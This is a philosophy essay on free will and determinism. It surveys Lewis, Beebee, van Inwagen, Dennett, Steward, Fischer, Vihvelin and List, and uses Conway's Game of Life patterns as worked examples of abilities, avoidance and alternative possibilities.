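Helen Beebee objects that most violations of law depend on the circumstances, unlike orphans or stones that outrun light. Lewis's definition covers only events that would violate the laws wherever they happened. Being in a pub doorway is lawful in itself, but being there a tenth of a second after sitting at a desk some distance away would violate the laws. Likewise, a live cell breaks the Life rule only if it comes on when its neighbours a step earlier should have kept it off. An ordinary action could therefore violate a law in some circumstances and not in others.

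Beebee imagines bidding for a house at an auction. A rival has just gone above her limit, the hammer is about to fall, and she decides not to raise her hand. Lewis would say that she could have raised it, and that if she had, the miracle would have happened earlier and would not have been an act of hers. Beebee asks why the miracle could not have been her decision to raise it. Lewis denied that raising her hand would be the miracle because an act that did not actually happen cannot begin until history has already diverged from its actual course. If the same reason ruled out the decision, it would rule out every miracle, since none of them actually happened either and each would need another before it.

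A defender of Lewis could answer that history might have diverged in many slightly different ways, so no particular event would definitely have been the miracle. But Lewis conceded in a footnote that in a world of discrete processes, one divergence might clearly be smaller than all its rivals. Life is such a world, and no violation in it can be smaller than one cell at one step. If a pattern's decision to fire were just a particular memory cell turning on, the smallest miracle could be the decision itself. In any pattern complex enough to deliberate, a decision may well have to involve many cells over many steps, with one cell at most starting it. But Beebee needs only one possible deterministic world in which the miracle and the decision coincide, and nothing in Lewis's theory rules out such a world.

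Saying that people can do only what they do in very similar worlds doesn't help either, because a world in which the decision is the miracle can be just as similar to ours as one in which the miracle comes slightly earlier. Beebee thinks the underlying problem is that Lewis needs two incompatible views of laws. If laws constrain events, it is hard to see how someone can be able to do something that requires a violation. But if laws merely describe events, they apply to acts in the same way as to other events, so it is hard to see why a violation should be possible in a neuron but impossible in a decision.

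In *Lewis's response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, Beebee later defended Lewis against van Inwagen's charge that acting freely in a deterministic world requires the ability to perform miracles. But Beebee maintained that Lewis cannot rule out that ability without a further account of abilities, on which what we are able to do depends roughly on what we would do if we chose.

### Laws as summaries

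Some compatibilists accept the descriptive view of laws, inspired by David Hume, on which laws are nothing more than regularities in what happens. In the most developed version, due to Frank Ramsey and Lewis, a regularity is a law if it belongs to the summary of the world's whole history that best combines simplicity with information. In *Humean Compatibilism*, Beebee and Mele imagine a scribe called Sam who records everything that happens, and a pattern expert called Pat who studies the list once the world has ended. Pat finds that some of the regularities, together with a description of the early universe, entail everything else on the list. She concludes that these regularities were the laws and that the world was deterministic.

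One evening, a man called Fred wondered whether to have toast the next morning, and he did have it. It was already true that evening that he would have toast, but few people think that this truth took away his ability to skip breakfast. On the Humean view, the laws consist partly of truths about what will happen, and Fred's breakfast is one of the events they summarise, so they didn't take away that ability either. If he had skipped breakfast, the laws would have been slightly different. Beebee and Mele therefore reject the premise that the laws are not up to us, because they think that what the laws are is partly up to Fred. They do not claim that he can break a law, since a regularity with an exception was never a law.

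Strangely, Fred is also able, in the same sense, to leap over Manchester Town Hall in a single bound, because nothing that has happened so far guarantees that he will not. Beebee and Mele accept this, but they add a more demanding sense of "able". In that sense, Fred can raise his arm, because he would if he decided to, but he cannot jump over the building, because he would fail if he tried.

Compatibilists who take a Humean view of laws, on which laws describe events rather than constrain them, face a problem about luck. Suppose Barney decides to steal his neighbour's cake, but in another possible world with exactly the same past he decides to go bowling. Nothing in his character or reasoning up to that moment explains the difference, so it looks like chance. Libertarians face the same problem, but compatibilists who think laws constrain events do not. Hetherington's "so-far" consequence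 argument modifies the original consequence argument and is meant to keep its force even if laws are Humean.

The Humean view is hard to believe about Life when it runs on a computer. The program contains the rule before step 0, and the machine uses it to work out every cell. The grid at step 500 therefore depends on the rule, and not the other way round. A Humean can reply that the computer is part of our world, and that the laws its circuits obey are summaries like any others. Even so, if the pattern had released its glider, the circuits would have made an error, and it is odd to say that a computer fault was up to a pattern on the screen.

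If a Life grid were the whole of reality, there would be no program behind it, and its rule could be a summary of what the cells do. That summary would be nearly complete very early. A cell and its eight neighbours have only $2^9 = 512$ possible arrangements, and on a large, busy grid most of these would have come up many times before step 500, always with the same result. For the pattern to have fired, one of these arrangements would have had to give a different result once. The best summary might then be the Life rule plus an exception for one cell at one step. A Humean can accept this, because on that view past regularity never guarantees what happens next. Anyone else will probably take it as a reason to think that rules do more than summarise.

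### Laws that run both ways

A compatibilist can instead keep the laws and reject the premise about the past. If the pattern had fired and nothing had broken the rule, the grid would have been different at every earlier step, including step 0, because two grids that match at one step match at all later ones.

Carl Hoefer's 2002 paper "Freedom from the Inside Out" argues for treating the past in this way. According to *Freedom vs. Eternalism* (2023), Hoefer thinks we believe that the past fixes the future, and not the reverse, because we picture the past as settled and the future as not yet real. He proposes replacing this picture with a block universe, in which all times are equally real and differ only in being earlier or later than one another. Physical laws typically work in both directions, so on his view, as *Free Will in the Block Universe* (2007) describes it, no one moment has a special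 role in determining the others. We could just as well start from a person's choice and treat the past as following from it. Hoefer has since largely given up the block universe, but he still holds that physics poses no real threat to freedom.

A small change to Life produces a world in which the laws run both ways. Let the next grid depend on the last two, so that

$$s_{t+1} = F(s_t) \oplus s_{t-1}$$

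where $\oplus$ means flipping each cell of the first grid that is live in the second. Flipping a cell twice restores it, so $s_{t-1} = F(s_t) \oplus s_{t+1}$. Any two successive grids now fix the entire history in both directions.

The consequence argument relies on the premise that no one can do anything about the past. It doesn't depend on the past having a special power over a pattern in this world, which the pattern would have no reason to believe in. Reversing the calculation does not obviously give anyone the ability to do something about the past. To reject the premise, a compatibilist has to say that the pattern was able to do something such that the past would have been different. *Free Will in the Block Universe* goes further and suggests that Hoefer should claim that people have widespread influence on the past, even on the scale of everyday objects. *Some Free Thinking about 'Thinking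 about Free Will'* also identifies the premise about the past as a possible flaw in van Inwagen's reasoning.

In *Ginet's Principle*, van Inwagen (2025) defends the premise that the past is untouchable. The title refers to the philosopher Carl Ginet's remark that "our freedom is the freedom to add to the given past." Van Inwagen names the actual past "Clio". If the past is not untouchable, he argues, then a person is able to do something that, if they did it, might let them truly say afterwards that Clio was not the actual past. He finds this impossible to believe, though he does not accuse those who disagree of denying the obvious.

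Different pasts can lead to the same grid in Conway's original Life, so the case for treating past and future alike is much weaker there. A pattern that took its own choice as the starting point could not derive the past from it.

This feature of Life also affects van Inwagen's latest version of the argument. He now assumes that any world that might have been actual, if someone had done something they were able to do, has the same laws as the actual world and shares at least one momentary state with it. If the actual world is deterministic in both directions, it follows that no other world might have been actual. But two different Life histories, one starting with an L-shaped triplet and the other with the block it turns into, share the rule and every grid from step 1 onwards. For Life, the argument therefore needs the stronger assumption suggested by Ginet's remark, that the whole past would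 have been the same. The conclusion then follows, because one starting grid and one rule give only one history.

Gardens of Eden, which are grids that no earlier grid can produce under the rule, set a further limit on keeping the rule by supposing a different past. Suppose the grid at step 500 were exactly as it was, except that the pattern had just released a glider. That grid might be a Garden of Eden, and then no starting grid could lead to it without breaking the rule. A different starting grid might still lead the pattern to release a glider, but other things on the grid at step 500 would then have to be different too.

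### What each side must accept

Van Inwagen doubts that either side can refute the other, and proposes weighing the difficulties of each position instead. Suppose it is already determined at five o'clock that Tim will have a third martini at 7:07. A compatibilist who holds the past fixed and says that Tim is able to stop at two must say that Tim is able to do something he will not do unless something causally impossible happens first. Van Inwagen illustrates how odd this is with a story about a promise. You believe in both determinism and free will, and you have somehow learned that you will answer "yes" to an important question. A friend begs you to promise to say "no". You want to reply that you could not keep the promise, but on your own view you may well be able to say "no", so it is unclear what your excuse is.

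Van Inwagen advises compatibilists to accept the consequence and argue that it is harmless. The impossible event could be as slight as Hume's example of a feather that rises when the wind is a little too weak to lift it. It would also never happen, because if Tim is determined to have three drinks, he is also determined not to use his ability to stop at two. He can have that ability without using it, just as a pane of glass that is determined never to break would still break if a brick hit it. Compatibilists who cannot accept even this can follow Fischer in giving up the ability to do otherwise while keeping moral responsibility.

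Incompatibilists rely on principles about the past and the laws of nature, and van Inwagen does not claim to be able to prove these principles. They must also accept that whether anyone has ever been able to raise a hand they kept down depends on what the laws of physics turn out to be. Beebee points out that if some of the relevant laws are deterministic and others are not, a person might have this ability on one occasion and lack it on the next, with no way of telling the difference. And if the laws leave even a tiny chance that an addict's craving will fail to produce its usual effect, the addict may turn out to have been able to do otherwise. The rules of Life are known to be deterministic, so an incompatibilist has to say that a pattern that weighs its options for a thousand steps is no more able to do otherwise than a blinker.

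## Abilities and avoidance in a deterministic world

Most people would say that a pattern that weighs its options has an ability that a blinker lacks. Compatibilists have tried in several ways to explain what that ability is and to show that determinism doesn't remove it.

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out in 1912 that we often say one thing that did not happen could have happened, while another could not. Moore could have walked a mile in twenty minutes one morning, but he could not have run two miles in five. A cat that spends the afternoon on the ground could have climbed a tree, but a dog lying next to it could not. These differences are real, so it must be wrong to say without qualification that nothing could have happened except what did. Moore granted that if everything has a cause, in some sense nothing else could have happened, but "could" may have more than one meaning.

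### Would have, had she chosen to

Moore suggested that "I could have" often means "I would have, if I had chosen to", which philosophers call the conditional analysis. On this analysis, a woman who stayed at home could have gone out if choosing to go out would have led her to do so. That conditional can be true even if the distant past and the laws of nature determined that she would choose to stay. Moore was not certain that this is all people mean by free will, but he could find no conclusive argument that they mean more.

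The conditional also marks a practical difference between crime and disease. A criminal would usually have avoided the crime if he had chosen to, whereas someone who catches a disease would often have caught it whatever he chose. Blame and punishment influence people's choices, so they may prevent crimes but cannot prevent infections that occur whatever people choose.

A. J. Ayer later added that freedom should be contrasted with constraint rather than with causation. An ordinary thief who resolved not to steal would not steal. A kleptomaniac would steal even if he resolved not to, so his deliberation makes no difference. For Ayer, a person acts freely if he would have acted otherwise had he so chosen, if his action is voluntary in a way that the kleptomaniac's is not, and if nobody compelled his choice. An action can meet all these conditions and still have a cause.

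We can test the conditional in Life. The pattern did not fire at step 500, but it would have if one cell in its memory had been on at step 490. Suppose the pattern scores its options, this cell records whether firing scored best, and choosing to fire consists in turning the cell on. Then the pattern would have fired if it had chosen to.

Roderick Chisholm argued in 1964 that such a conditional is not enough to establish an ability. Imagine a murderer who would have held his fire if he had chosen to, but who could not have chosen to. He could not have held his fire, although the conditional is true of him. To establish the ability, we have to add that he could have chosen differently. If we analyse that in the same way, we get "he would have chosen differently if he had chosen to", and then we have to ask whether he could have made that earlier choice.

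Keith Lehrer gave a less violent example in 1968, in reply to Bruce Aune, who doubted that merely failing to choose an action could make anyone unable to do it. Someone offers Lehrer a bowl of sweets that includes small red sugar balls. They remind him of drops of blood, and his aversion is so severe that he cannot choose one. The conditional "if he chose to take one, he would" is true, since nothing is wrong with his arm, but he is unable to take one. Compatibilists had argued that the ability must be consistent with determinism because the conditional is. The example only has to be possible to refute that argument, which requires that the conditional can never be true of someone who lacks the ability.

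A damaged pattern in Life could have the same defect. Suppose the part that compares the scores has jammed and never turns the memory cell on. If we turn the cell on by hand, the glider still leaves on time. The conditional is true of both this pattern and a working one, yet only the working one seems able to choose to fire. An incompatibilist will say that the working pattern could not have chosen to fire either, given the grid it was in. To answer this, a compatibilist needs an account of ability that covers choosing as well as acting.

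### Dennett's avoiders

In *Freedom Evolves*, Dennett attacks the idea that determinism makes everything inevitable. He takes "inevitable" to mean "unavoidable" and argues in five steps:

1. Some deterministic worlds contain avoiders that avoid harms.
2. So in some deterministic worlds, there are things that something avoids.
3. Whatever an avoider avoids is avoidable, or "evitable".
4. So in some deterministic worlds, not everything is inevitable.
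5. So determinism does not imply inevitability.

Dennett uses Life to argue for the first step. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguishes the physical level, where there are only cells and the rule, from the design level, where there are gliders, eaters and other lasting objects. Avoidance belongs to the design level, so it may exist even though the rule for cells does not mention it. The encyclopedia gives the example of gliders avoiding eaters, but a glider does not respond to an eater until the two collide. A better example would be a pattern that reacted to an approaching glider by putting a block in its path. Dennett then tells an evolutionary story in which, as Fischer recounts, simple organisms develop into creatures that can foresee threats to their plans and make choices that help them escape.

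Dennett invents a sceptic called Conrad, who objects that what happens in Life only looks like avoidance. Conrad thinks real avoidance prevents something that was going to happen. In Life, the starting grid and the rule settle what is going to happen, and that always happens. Dennett replies that if a baseball flies at your face and you see it and duck, this is surely real avoidance. Yet the ball was never going to hit you, because its approach would make you duck.

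In his interview with Reason, Dennett says instead that the ball was "going to" hit you until you saw it and ducked. Both descriptions make sense, because "going to" can refer either to what the complete state of the world determines or to what would happen if you did not react. In Life, we could compute both outcomes by running a grid once as it is and once with the pattern's reaction removed. Avoidance requires only that the two runs differ. Conrad may want an avoider to change what will actually happen, but no one could do that even in a world governed by chance, because whatever happens after our efforts is what was going to happen.

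Dennett concludes that avoidance in Life differs from ours only in complexity, and that anyone who infers inevitability from determinism must now justify that inference.

### Which events were avoidable

Steward accepts for the sake of argument that Life contains avoiders, but she finds two ways to read the steps that follow. On the first reading, the avoided events are the counterexamples to inevitability. The baseball's hitting your face was avoidable, so it was not inevitable. But it never happened, and no incompatibilist thinks that events that do not happen are inevitable. Incompatibilists make their claim about events that do happen, such as your ducking. On this reading, the argument is sound, but everybody already accepted its conclusion.

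The second reading adds two premises: whatever is avoidable could have come about, and if an avoided event could have come about, what happened in its place was not inevitable. With these premises, the argument does apply to your ducking. But Dennett defines determinism as the thesis that at any instant exactly one future is physically possible, so he has to explain how the ball could have hit you. Steward finds his explanation in a later chapter of the book, on what "possible" means.

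### Austin's putt

Taylor and Dennett (2010), in *Who's Still Afraid of Determinism?*, develop this account of possibility with a simple model. They treat a possible world as a function that gives the value 1 to every point of space and time that contains matter and 0 to every point that does not. A history of Life has the same form, with $f(x,y,t) = 1$ if the cell at $(x,y)$ is live at step $t$. For any set $X$ of such worlds, let $\Diamond_X\,\varphi$ mean that $\varphi$ is true in at least one world in $X$, and $\Box_X\,\varphi$ that it is true in all of them. "Austin could have holed the putt" then becomes

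$$\Diamond_X\,(\text{Austin holes the putt})$$

The example comes from a footnote by the philosopher J. L. Austin. He misses a very short putt and kicks himself because he could have holed it. He means that he could have holed it in "conditions as they precisely were", not that he would have holed it under other conditions. Nor does he mean that he would have holed it if he had tried, since he did try. If Austin is right, the conditional analysis also fails in the opposite way from Lehrer's case, because Austin had the ability to hole the putt but the conditional is false.

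For Taylor and Dennett, the answer depends on which worlds belong to $X$. Suppose Austin, a hopeless golfer, misses a putt. If $X$ includes worlds in which he has had years of lessons, he holes the putt in some of them, but this does not show that he could have holed it that day. So $X$ should contain only worlds much like the actual one. If it contained only worlds exactly like the actual one just before the putt, then under determinism he would miss in all of them. Taylor and Dennett see no good reason to make $X$ that small.

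Part of their case is that nobody assesses abilities in this way. One of Dennett's examples is a steamship travelling at 20 knots that can do 25. Someone who insisted on exactly the present conditions would have to say that it can only go at 20. Miessler, in *Daniel Dennett is Wrong About Free Will*, quotes him making the same point about a car travelling at 60 miles an hour. It can do 80, but only if the driver presses harder on the accelerator, and replaying the same moment forever would never reveal this. Austin says that "further experiments" might confirm that he could have holed the putt. In a passage quoted by Skeptic Ink, Dennett says that such experiments can show this only because conditions vary slightly between trials.

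The proposal is easy to apply in Life. Suppose $X$ contains the actual grid at step 490 and every grid that differs from it in exactly one cell of a 21-by-21 square covering the pattern's memory. This gives 442 grids, and we can run each one for ten steps. In at least one of them the memory cell is on and the pattern fires, so relative to this set the pattern could have fired. If $X$ contains only the actual grid, the pattern could not have fired.

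### Two kinds of inevitability

Steward uses this flexibility against Dennett. Calling an outcome inevitable roughly means that nothing else could have happened, so if the meaning of "could" depends on which worlds we consider, the meaning of "inevitable" must too. An outcome is inevitable in the broad sense if it occurs in every world that closely resembles the actual one. It is inevitable in the narrow sense if it occurs in every world that has the same laws and exactly the same state at some earlier time. In the notation above, both are $\Box_X\,\varphi$ with different sets $X$. Determinism implies that everything that happens is inevitable in the narrow sense, but it does not imply this for the broad sense. Dennett therefore has not established the unqualified claim that determinism does not imply inevitability.

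Dennett might reply that the narrow sense of "inevitable" is not a real sense of the word. "Inevitable by whom?" he asks, since the universe is not an agent trying to avoid anything. Steward answers that we call events "impossible" even when they involve no agent, although the word comes from a verb meaning "to be able". Likewise, we can say that events in Life were bound to go as they did.

She also doubts that the broad sense offers much comfort. People who worry about determinism want to know what they could have done in their actual situation. Dennett tells them things could have gone differently if conditions had been slightly different, but he does not explain why this should settle their worry.

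### Abilities in the actual world

Steward thinks that we judge what someone could have done by considering the actual situation, not by surveying other possible worlds. Suppose you regret turning right at a junction and say that you could have turned left. To check this, you think back to the junction and recall that nothing blocked the road to the left, no sign prohibited the turn and nobody was holding a gun to your head.

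We can use other possible worlds to work out what would have happened. Suppose a duck quacked as Austin struck the ball. If he holes the putt in all the closest worlds without a quack, he would have holed it if the duck had kept quiet. If he holes it in only some of them, he might have holed it, and if he holes it in most of them, he very likely would have. None of these is the same as being able to hole it. A person with no skill might hole a putt by luck. And if the quack made Austin decide to attempt the putt, he probably would not have holed it without the duck, even though he had the skill. We could ask instead whether he *could* have holed it in those other worlds, but answering that would require a further set of worlds, and so on without end.

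The one-cell changes in Life support this point. A blinker vanishes if it loses a cell, but nobody would call this an ability. The jammed pattern also fires in the altered grid where its memory cell is on. To get the right answer about the two patterns, we have to vary the scores and keep the comparing mechanism fixed. We know to do this because we already regard the mechanism as the source of the ability.

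According to Steward, "Austin could have holed that putt" means that he had an ability that made success likely when he tried. The evidence for this is that he was a good golfer on good form, facing a short putt on a smooth green in light wind. These are all facts about the actual world, so she rejects Dennett's concession that Austin could not have holed the putt in conditions precisely as they were. Someone who asks whether the athlete Slesarenko could have won the high jump, given that he had strained his thigh, is asking whether he could have won and drawing attention to the strain. "Given conditions as they precisely were" works in the same way, so it is still true that Austin could have holed the putt. We cannot take the phrase as an instruction to imagine what he would have done if conditions had been exactly as they were, because they were that way and he missed.

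An incompatibilist can accept this as a point about English and still ask whether the laws allow any history that matches the actual one up to the putt and then has the ball go in. That question makes sense whether or not people use "could" to ask it, and in Life we can answer the equivalent question by calculation.

Steward is not a compatibilist. Without Dennett's two kinds of possibility, she sees no way that other things could have happened if exactly one future was physically possible. She concludes that in a deterministic world, avoided events could not have come about. We can still say that patterns in Life avoid things, as long as we don't imply that those things could have happened, or we can refuse to call it avoidance. She thinks this choice is largely one of terminology. She also says that our world certainly contains alternative possibilities, even if Life does not, and that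 we would need a very good reason to take determinism seriously because it conflicts with so many of our everyday claims about what people can do.

Much of this depends on Steward's definition of determinism, which already contains the word "possible". She notes that her claims may not all hold for other definitions. If determinism means only that the past and the laws entail the future, it does not obviously conflict with her account of ability. Austin could have the same skill in a deterministic world, and golfers like him could hole most of their short putts there. By that standard, the working pattern in Life has an ability to fire. The conflict is clearer for opportunities, such as the chance to turn left, but Steward concentrates on abilities and says little about opportunities. Everyday claims about what people can do would also be weak evidence against a well-supported deterministic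 physics, because people make them without checking whether the laws allow more than one future.

### Fischer's exchange with Dennett

Dennett challenges his opponents to explain why anyone should care about the narrow sense of possibility. Fischer answers that people picture their options as branching off from the actual past. He calls the alternative, in which each path a person could take has its own past, "as unintuitive as it is unlovely". He also doubts that philosophers would have worried about this kind of freedom for thousands of years if it were as uninteresting as Dennett says.

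The two continued the argument in a journal in 2005, in an exchange that Ackermans (2017) describes in *Compatibilism and the Basic Argument*. Taylor and Dennett had claimed to find an elementary logical error in van Inwagen's consequence argument. On their definition, I have the power to cause an event only if, in worlds like ours, the event would not occur without some action of mine. I may therefore be able to cause one event but not a second event that the first entails, because the second might have happened without me. Fischer replied that the argument becomes valid if causing an event only requires an action that guarantees it, though he admitted that this is not the ordinary idea of causing. Ackermans points out that almost anything I do at noon on a sunny day would then count as causing the sun to shine at noon.

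Fischer also offered a version that does not mention causes. It turns his picture of branching options into the principle that I have the power to do something only if my doing it can extend the actual past under the actual laws. Dennett replied that it is "unmotivated" to insist on holding the past fixed down to the last electron. But the way we picture our options is a reason to do so. Dennett's examples of ships and cars do not address this reason, because when we ask how fast a ship can go, we are not usually wondering which of several futures is open to it.

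Ackermans tries to defend Dennett by changing what "the past" refers to. Nobody knows the complete state of the world, so when people think of their options as extending the past, they may mean only the past as they know it. Many possible worlds fit what a person knows, and the person may act differently in different ones, so more than one option can extend the known past even if determinism is true. This helps to explain why options seem open, but it does not show that a person can take them. Locke's man in the locked room did not know that the door was locked, so his leaving was consistent with everything he knew, but he could not leave.

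### Abilities as dispositions

Other compatibilists have returned to Moore's idea by treating abilities as dispositions. A disposition is a property, such as fragility or solubility, that shows itself under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on abilities notes that something can have a disposition, like an ability, without ever manifesting it. An eater that no glider ever reaches still has the disposition to destroy gliders, and the rule of Life guarantees that it would destroy one that arrived on the right path. So determinism is compatible with unexercised dispositions and, if abilities are dispositions, with unexercised abilities too.

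Whittle (2010), in *Dispositional Abilities*, describes Michael Smith, Kadri Vihvelin and Michael Fara as reviving the traditional compatibilist project by analysing abilities as dispositions. Not every disposition is an ability. *Are Abilities Dispositions?* gives the example of being disposed to let implicit bias influence one's judgement, and summarises the new theory as roughly the view that abilities are dispositions to do what one intends to do.

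This theory improves on the simple conditional because a disposition can remain when something prevents it from showing. A glass wrapped in thick foam is still fragile, although it would not break if someone dropped it. Vihvelin therefore looks for features inside the agent that would produce the action if the agent tried and those features stayed in place. The theory can also accommodate Austin's putting example, since a disposition to hole short putts need not succeed every time.

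The dispositional account has to cover choosing as well as acting if it is to deal with Lehrer's sweets, and Vihvelin counts the ability to choose for reasons among the dispositions that make up free will. The working pattern in Life has a simple counterpart of this ability, since it would turn its memory cell on if firing scored better. The jammed pattern would leave the cell off even then. A person with an ordinary dislike of red sweets would choose one if the reward were large enough, but the person in Lehrer's example would not choose one whatever the reward.

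Randolph Clarke criticised the theory in a 2009 paper. He accepts that one kind of capacity to act consists in having a disposition, but argues that this leaves the main points of the dispute about free will unresolved. One reason to think so is that people keep many capacities in situations where they cannot use them. A good swimmer chained to a post can still swim in the general sense, but she cannot swim to a drowning child. Whittle similarly distinguishes global abilities, which a person has across a wide range of circumstances, from local abilities, which concern what the person can do in particular circumstances.

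Vihvelin recognises that a disposition alone is not enough and adds that the person must be in circumstances favourable to exercising it. Someone who decides to stay on the beach is in such circumstances, but the chained swimmer is not. *Abilities to do otherwise* argues that circumstances have to be part of the definition of an ability from the start, and that this undermines Vihvelin's account. Her disagreement with incompatibilists is then about what the circumstances include. Vihvelin can say that nothing prevented the person on the beach from swimming. An incompatibilist will answer that if the circumstances include the complete state of the world, including that person's brain, then they guaranteed that the disposition to swim would go unused.

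### The ability that survives

Three patterns in Life make the remaining dispute easier to see. One works properly, one has a jammed comparing mechanism, and one is missing only its glider gun. None releases a glider at step 500. The table shows whether each would release one under different assumptions.

| Pattern | If we turn on the memory cell | If firing scores better | If the grid is exactly as it was |
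|---|---|---|---|
| Working | yes | yes | no |
| Jammed | yes | no | no |
| No gun | no | no | no |

The first column corresponds to the conditional analysis, which treats the jammed pattern as able to fire. The second is closer to what Dennett and the dispositional theorists mean by ability. By that standard, only the working pattern counts as able to fire, and determinism doesn't remove this difference between the patterns. An engineer would use it to decide which pattern needed repair. Moore's practical reason for distinguishing crimes from diseases also applies here, because blame and the threat of punishment can influence someone who responds to reasons.

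Incompatibilists do not deny any of this, because their claim is about the third column, where determinism makes every answer "no". Compatibilists can fairly say that a sense of "could" that gives the same answer for all three patterns is useless for most purposes, but it may still be useful when we ask what someone deserves. A thief who would have left a wallet alone if a police officer had been nearby responds to reasons, and the threat of punishment might deter him. This does not show that he could have left the wallet alone with no officer in sight, which is the situation for which people blame him. He looks more blameworthy if he would also have left it alone had he thought for a moment about its owner, because the better choice required so small a change. But if determinism is true, the state of the world before his birth and the laws of nature entailed that he would not have that thought.

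## Whether an agent can have options that its parts lack

None of the three patterns could have released a glider if every cell of the grid had to stay as it was. In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, the philosopher Christian List (2014) argues that this condition holds too much fixed. He thinks that when we ask what an agent can do, we should hold fixed only the agent's beliefs, desires and large-scale surroundings, as psychology would describe them. Many arrangements of cells or atoms fit the same description, and they need not all lead to the same action.

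List thinks the conditional and dispositional accounts of ability are too weak, because a person can satisfy both even if they could not possibly have acted differently. On his view, free will requires that another action be possible outright. He tries to show that even a deterministic world can meet this requirement.

### One deliberation, two microstates

A microstate is a system's complete fine-grained condition, and a macrostate is a coarser description that many microstates share. In Conway's Game of Life, the microstate is the state of every cell, and one possible macrostate is the number of live cells. If that number is three, it may be four, three or zero at the next step, because an L-shaped triplet becomes a block, a blinker keeps three live cells, and three cells far apart all die. So the number of live cells at one step does not determine the number at the next, even though the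 rule determines what every cell does.

An agent at a fork in a path could be in microstate $a$ or $b$. Both count as "deliberating", but the laws lead from $a$ to going left and from $b$ to going right.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History A, microstates | $a_1$ | $a$ | $a_3$ |
| History B, microstates | $b_1$ | $b$ | $b_3$ |
| History A, macrostates | reaches the fork | deliberating | goes left |
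| History B, macrostates | reaches the fork | deliberating | goes right |

The microstates of the two histories differ at every step, and neither history branches. The macrostates are the same until step 2 and then differ.

List makes this precise. Let $h_t$ be the part of a history $h$ up to time $t$. A system is deterministic if, for any two possible histories $h$ and $h'$, $h_t = h'_t$ implies $h = h'$. Let $\sigma$ map each microstate to its macrostate, so that $\sigma(a) = \sigma(b) = \text{deliberating}$. The histories of microstates are deterministic, but the histories we get by applying $\sigma$ at each step are not. An event is possible at $t$ if it happens in some possible history that matches the actual one up to $t$. If A is the actual history, going right is impossible at step 2 when we compare microstates, but possible when we compare macrostates.

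The example relies on two assumptions that many philosophers accept. The first, supervenience, is that an agent's macrostate cannot differ unless the microstate does. The second, multiple realisability, is that different microstates can give rise to the same macrostate. List concludes that "only one future is physically possible" does not imply "only one action is possible for the agent".

The mathematics is correct but not enough to establish free will. Three live cells don't have options just because their number doesn't determine how many cells will be live at the next step. An argument for free will also has to explain why descriptions of agents deserve special treatment.

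### Three conditions for free will

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets out three conditions that he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient:

- **Intentional agency:** the agent pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has different courses of action to choose from.
- **Causal control:** its intentional states are the difference-making causes of what it does.

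A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if the agent would not have acted that way without it, and would still have acted that way with it in other similar circumstances. Suppose someone raises an arm to vote "yes" in a committee. The arm would have stayed down without the intention to vote "yes", and it would still have gone up if the intention had been the same but the setting slightly different.

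The exact microstate of the voter's brain fails this test. If one neuron had fired a moment later, the microstate would have been different, but the voter would probably still have intended to vote "yes" and raised their arm. List accepts that a brain state implements the intention, but he denies that this makes the brain state the right cause to cite.

The test is harder to pass at the fork. The agent deliberates in both histories, so deliberation can't make the difference between going left and going right. List could say that deliberation ends in an intention, which makes the difference to where the agent walks. But which intention the agent forms still depends on whether the microstate was $a$ or $b$.

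### Why List thinks the options are real

In *Mechanical Choices* (2022), List argues that we should believe in options for the same reason that we believe in electrons. We have good reason to think something exists if a scientific explanation needs it and it is consistent with the rest of science. Explanations of human behaviour assume that people have several options, consider them in some way and choose one. We could not explain why someone voted for one party over another without assuming that the voter could choose between them, and nobody could give a useful explanation in terms of atoms. The example of $a$ and $b$ is meant to show that such options are consistent with deterministic physics.

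Economists' models provide some further support. Adding or removing an option can change what a model predicts people will do, even if nobody would have chosen that option. List thinks this is hard to understand unless people could have chosen the option in at least some thin sense.

He also appeals to the linguist Angelika Kratzer's theory that "can" always carries an unspoken "in view of" something. "Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar" normally means that he could have made that choice in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the entire physical history of the world.

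List accepts that people would not have free will in his sense if our best theory of psychology turned out to be deterministic. He thinks this is unlikely, because factors such as genes and upbringing explain only part of the variation in people's behaviour.

Reliable agents are a problem for this view. If we describe the working pattern in Life by its options and their scores, the description allows only one choice, because the pattern always takes the option with the highest score as long as its mechanism works. We can make the description allow more than one choice by leaving out the scores or by including grids in which the mechanism fails, but neither change seems to give the pattern more freedom.

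List discusses the similar case of Martin Luther, who reportedly said "Here I stand; I can do no other" when he refused to recant his criticism of the Church. Dennett treats this as a free choice without alternatives. List replies that Luther could have recanted, but only by betraying his convictions. Theories of choice distinguish what an agent can do from what it would be rational to do, and they allow for weakness of will.

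This distinction makes sense, but it does not show that Luther could have recanted. On List's definition, he could have done so only if there is a possible physical history that matches the actual one in every psychological respect up to that moment, and in which he then recants. Such a history may well exist for a human brain, but may not for a well-built pattern in Life.

### The agent is always in one microstate

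A deliberating agent is always in some particular microstate, and if that microstate is $a$, the agent will go left. In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?* (2020), Gebharter bases an objection on this observation, using a small probabilistic model.

The model has three physical states, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The second and third look the same at the level of the agent but lead to different actions. Given the agent-level state they share, the second has a probability of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375 and the third 0.625, so both actions seem possible. But if determinism is true, Gebharter argues, the past and the laws have already fixed which state the world is in. That state should have a probability of 1 and the others 0, leaving only one possible action. Probabilities between 0 and 1 could represent what an agent knows about its own physical state. They might then explain why the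 agent feels free, but they would not show that it is free.

List rejects the objection that this openness only reflects our ignorance. He says that a system can be deterministic at one level of description and not at another, and that it would be arbitrary to count only the lowest level. Air molecules may follow deterministic laws even if, at the level of weather, a rise in temperature only makes a thunderstorm more likely. We don't regard DNA or institutions as less real than electrons, so he sees no reason to dismiss openness at the level of agents.

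I think this reply is partly successful. Knowing only that a grid has three live cells does not determine how many it will have next. This is a fact about the description, so it remains true even for someone who can see every cell. But it is of little use to someone who wonders what they can do, because the actual grid still has only one successor.

List himself objects to the older conditional analysis on similar grounds. He points out that the closest worlds in which a person acts differently may be ones in which the universe began differently, which the person had no way of reaching. Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, show that his own account has the same feature. Suppose a woman is deciding between tea and coffee. Her deliberation could have any of three microstates, one leading to her drinking tea, one to coffee and one to vodka. If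 her actual microstate leads to tea, the other two occur only in worlds with a different physical past or different laws.

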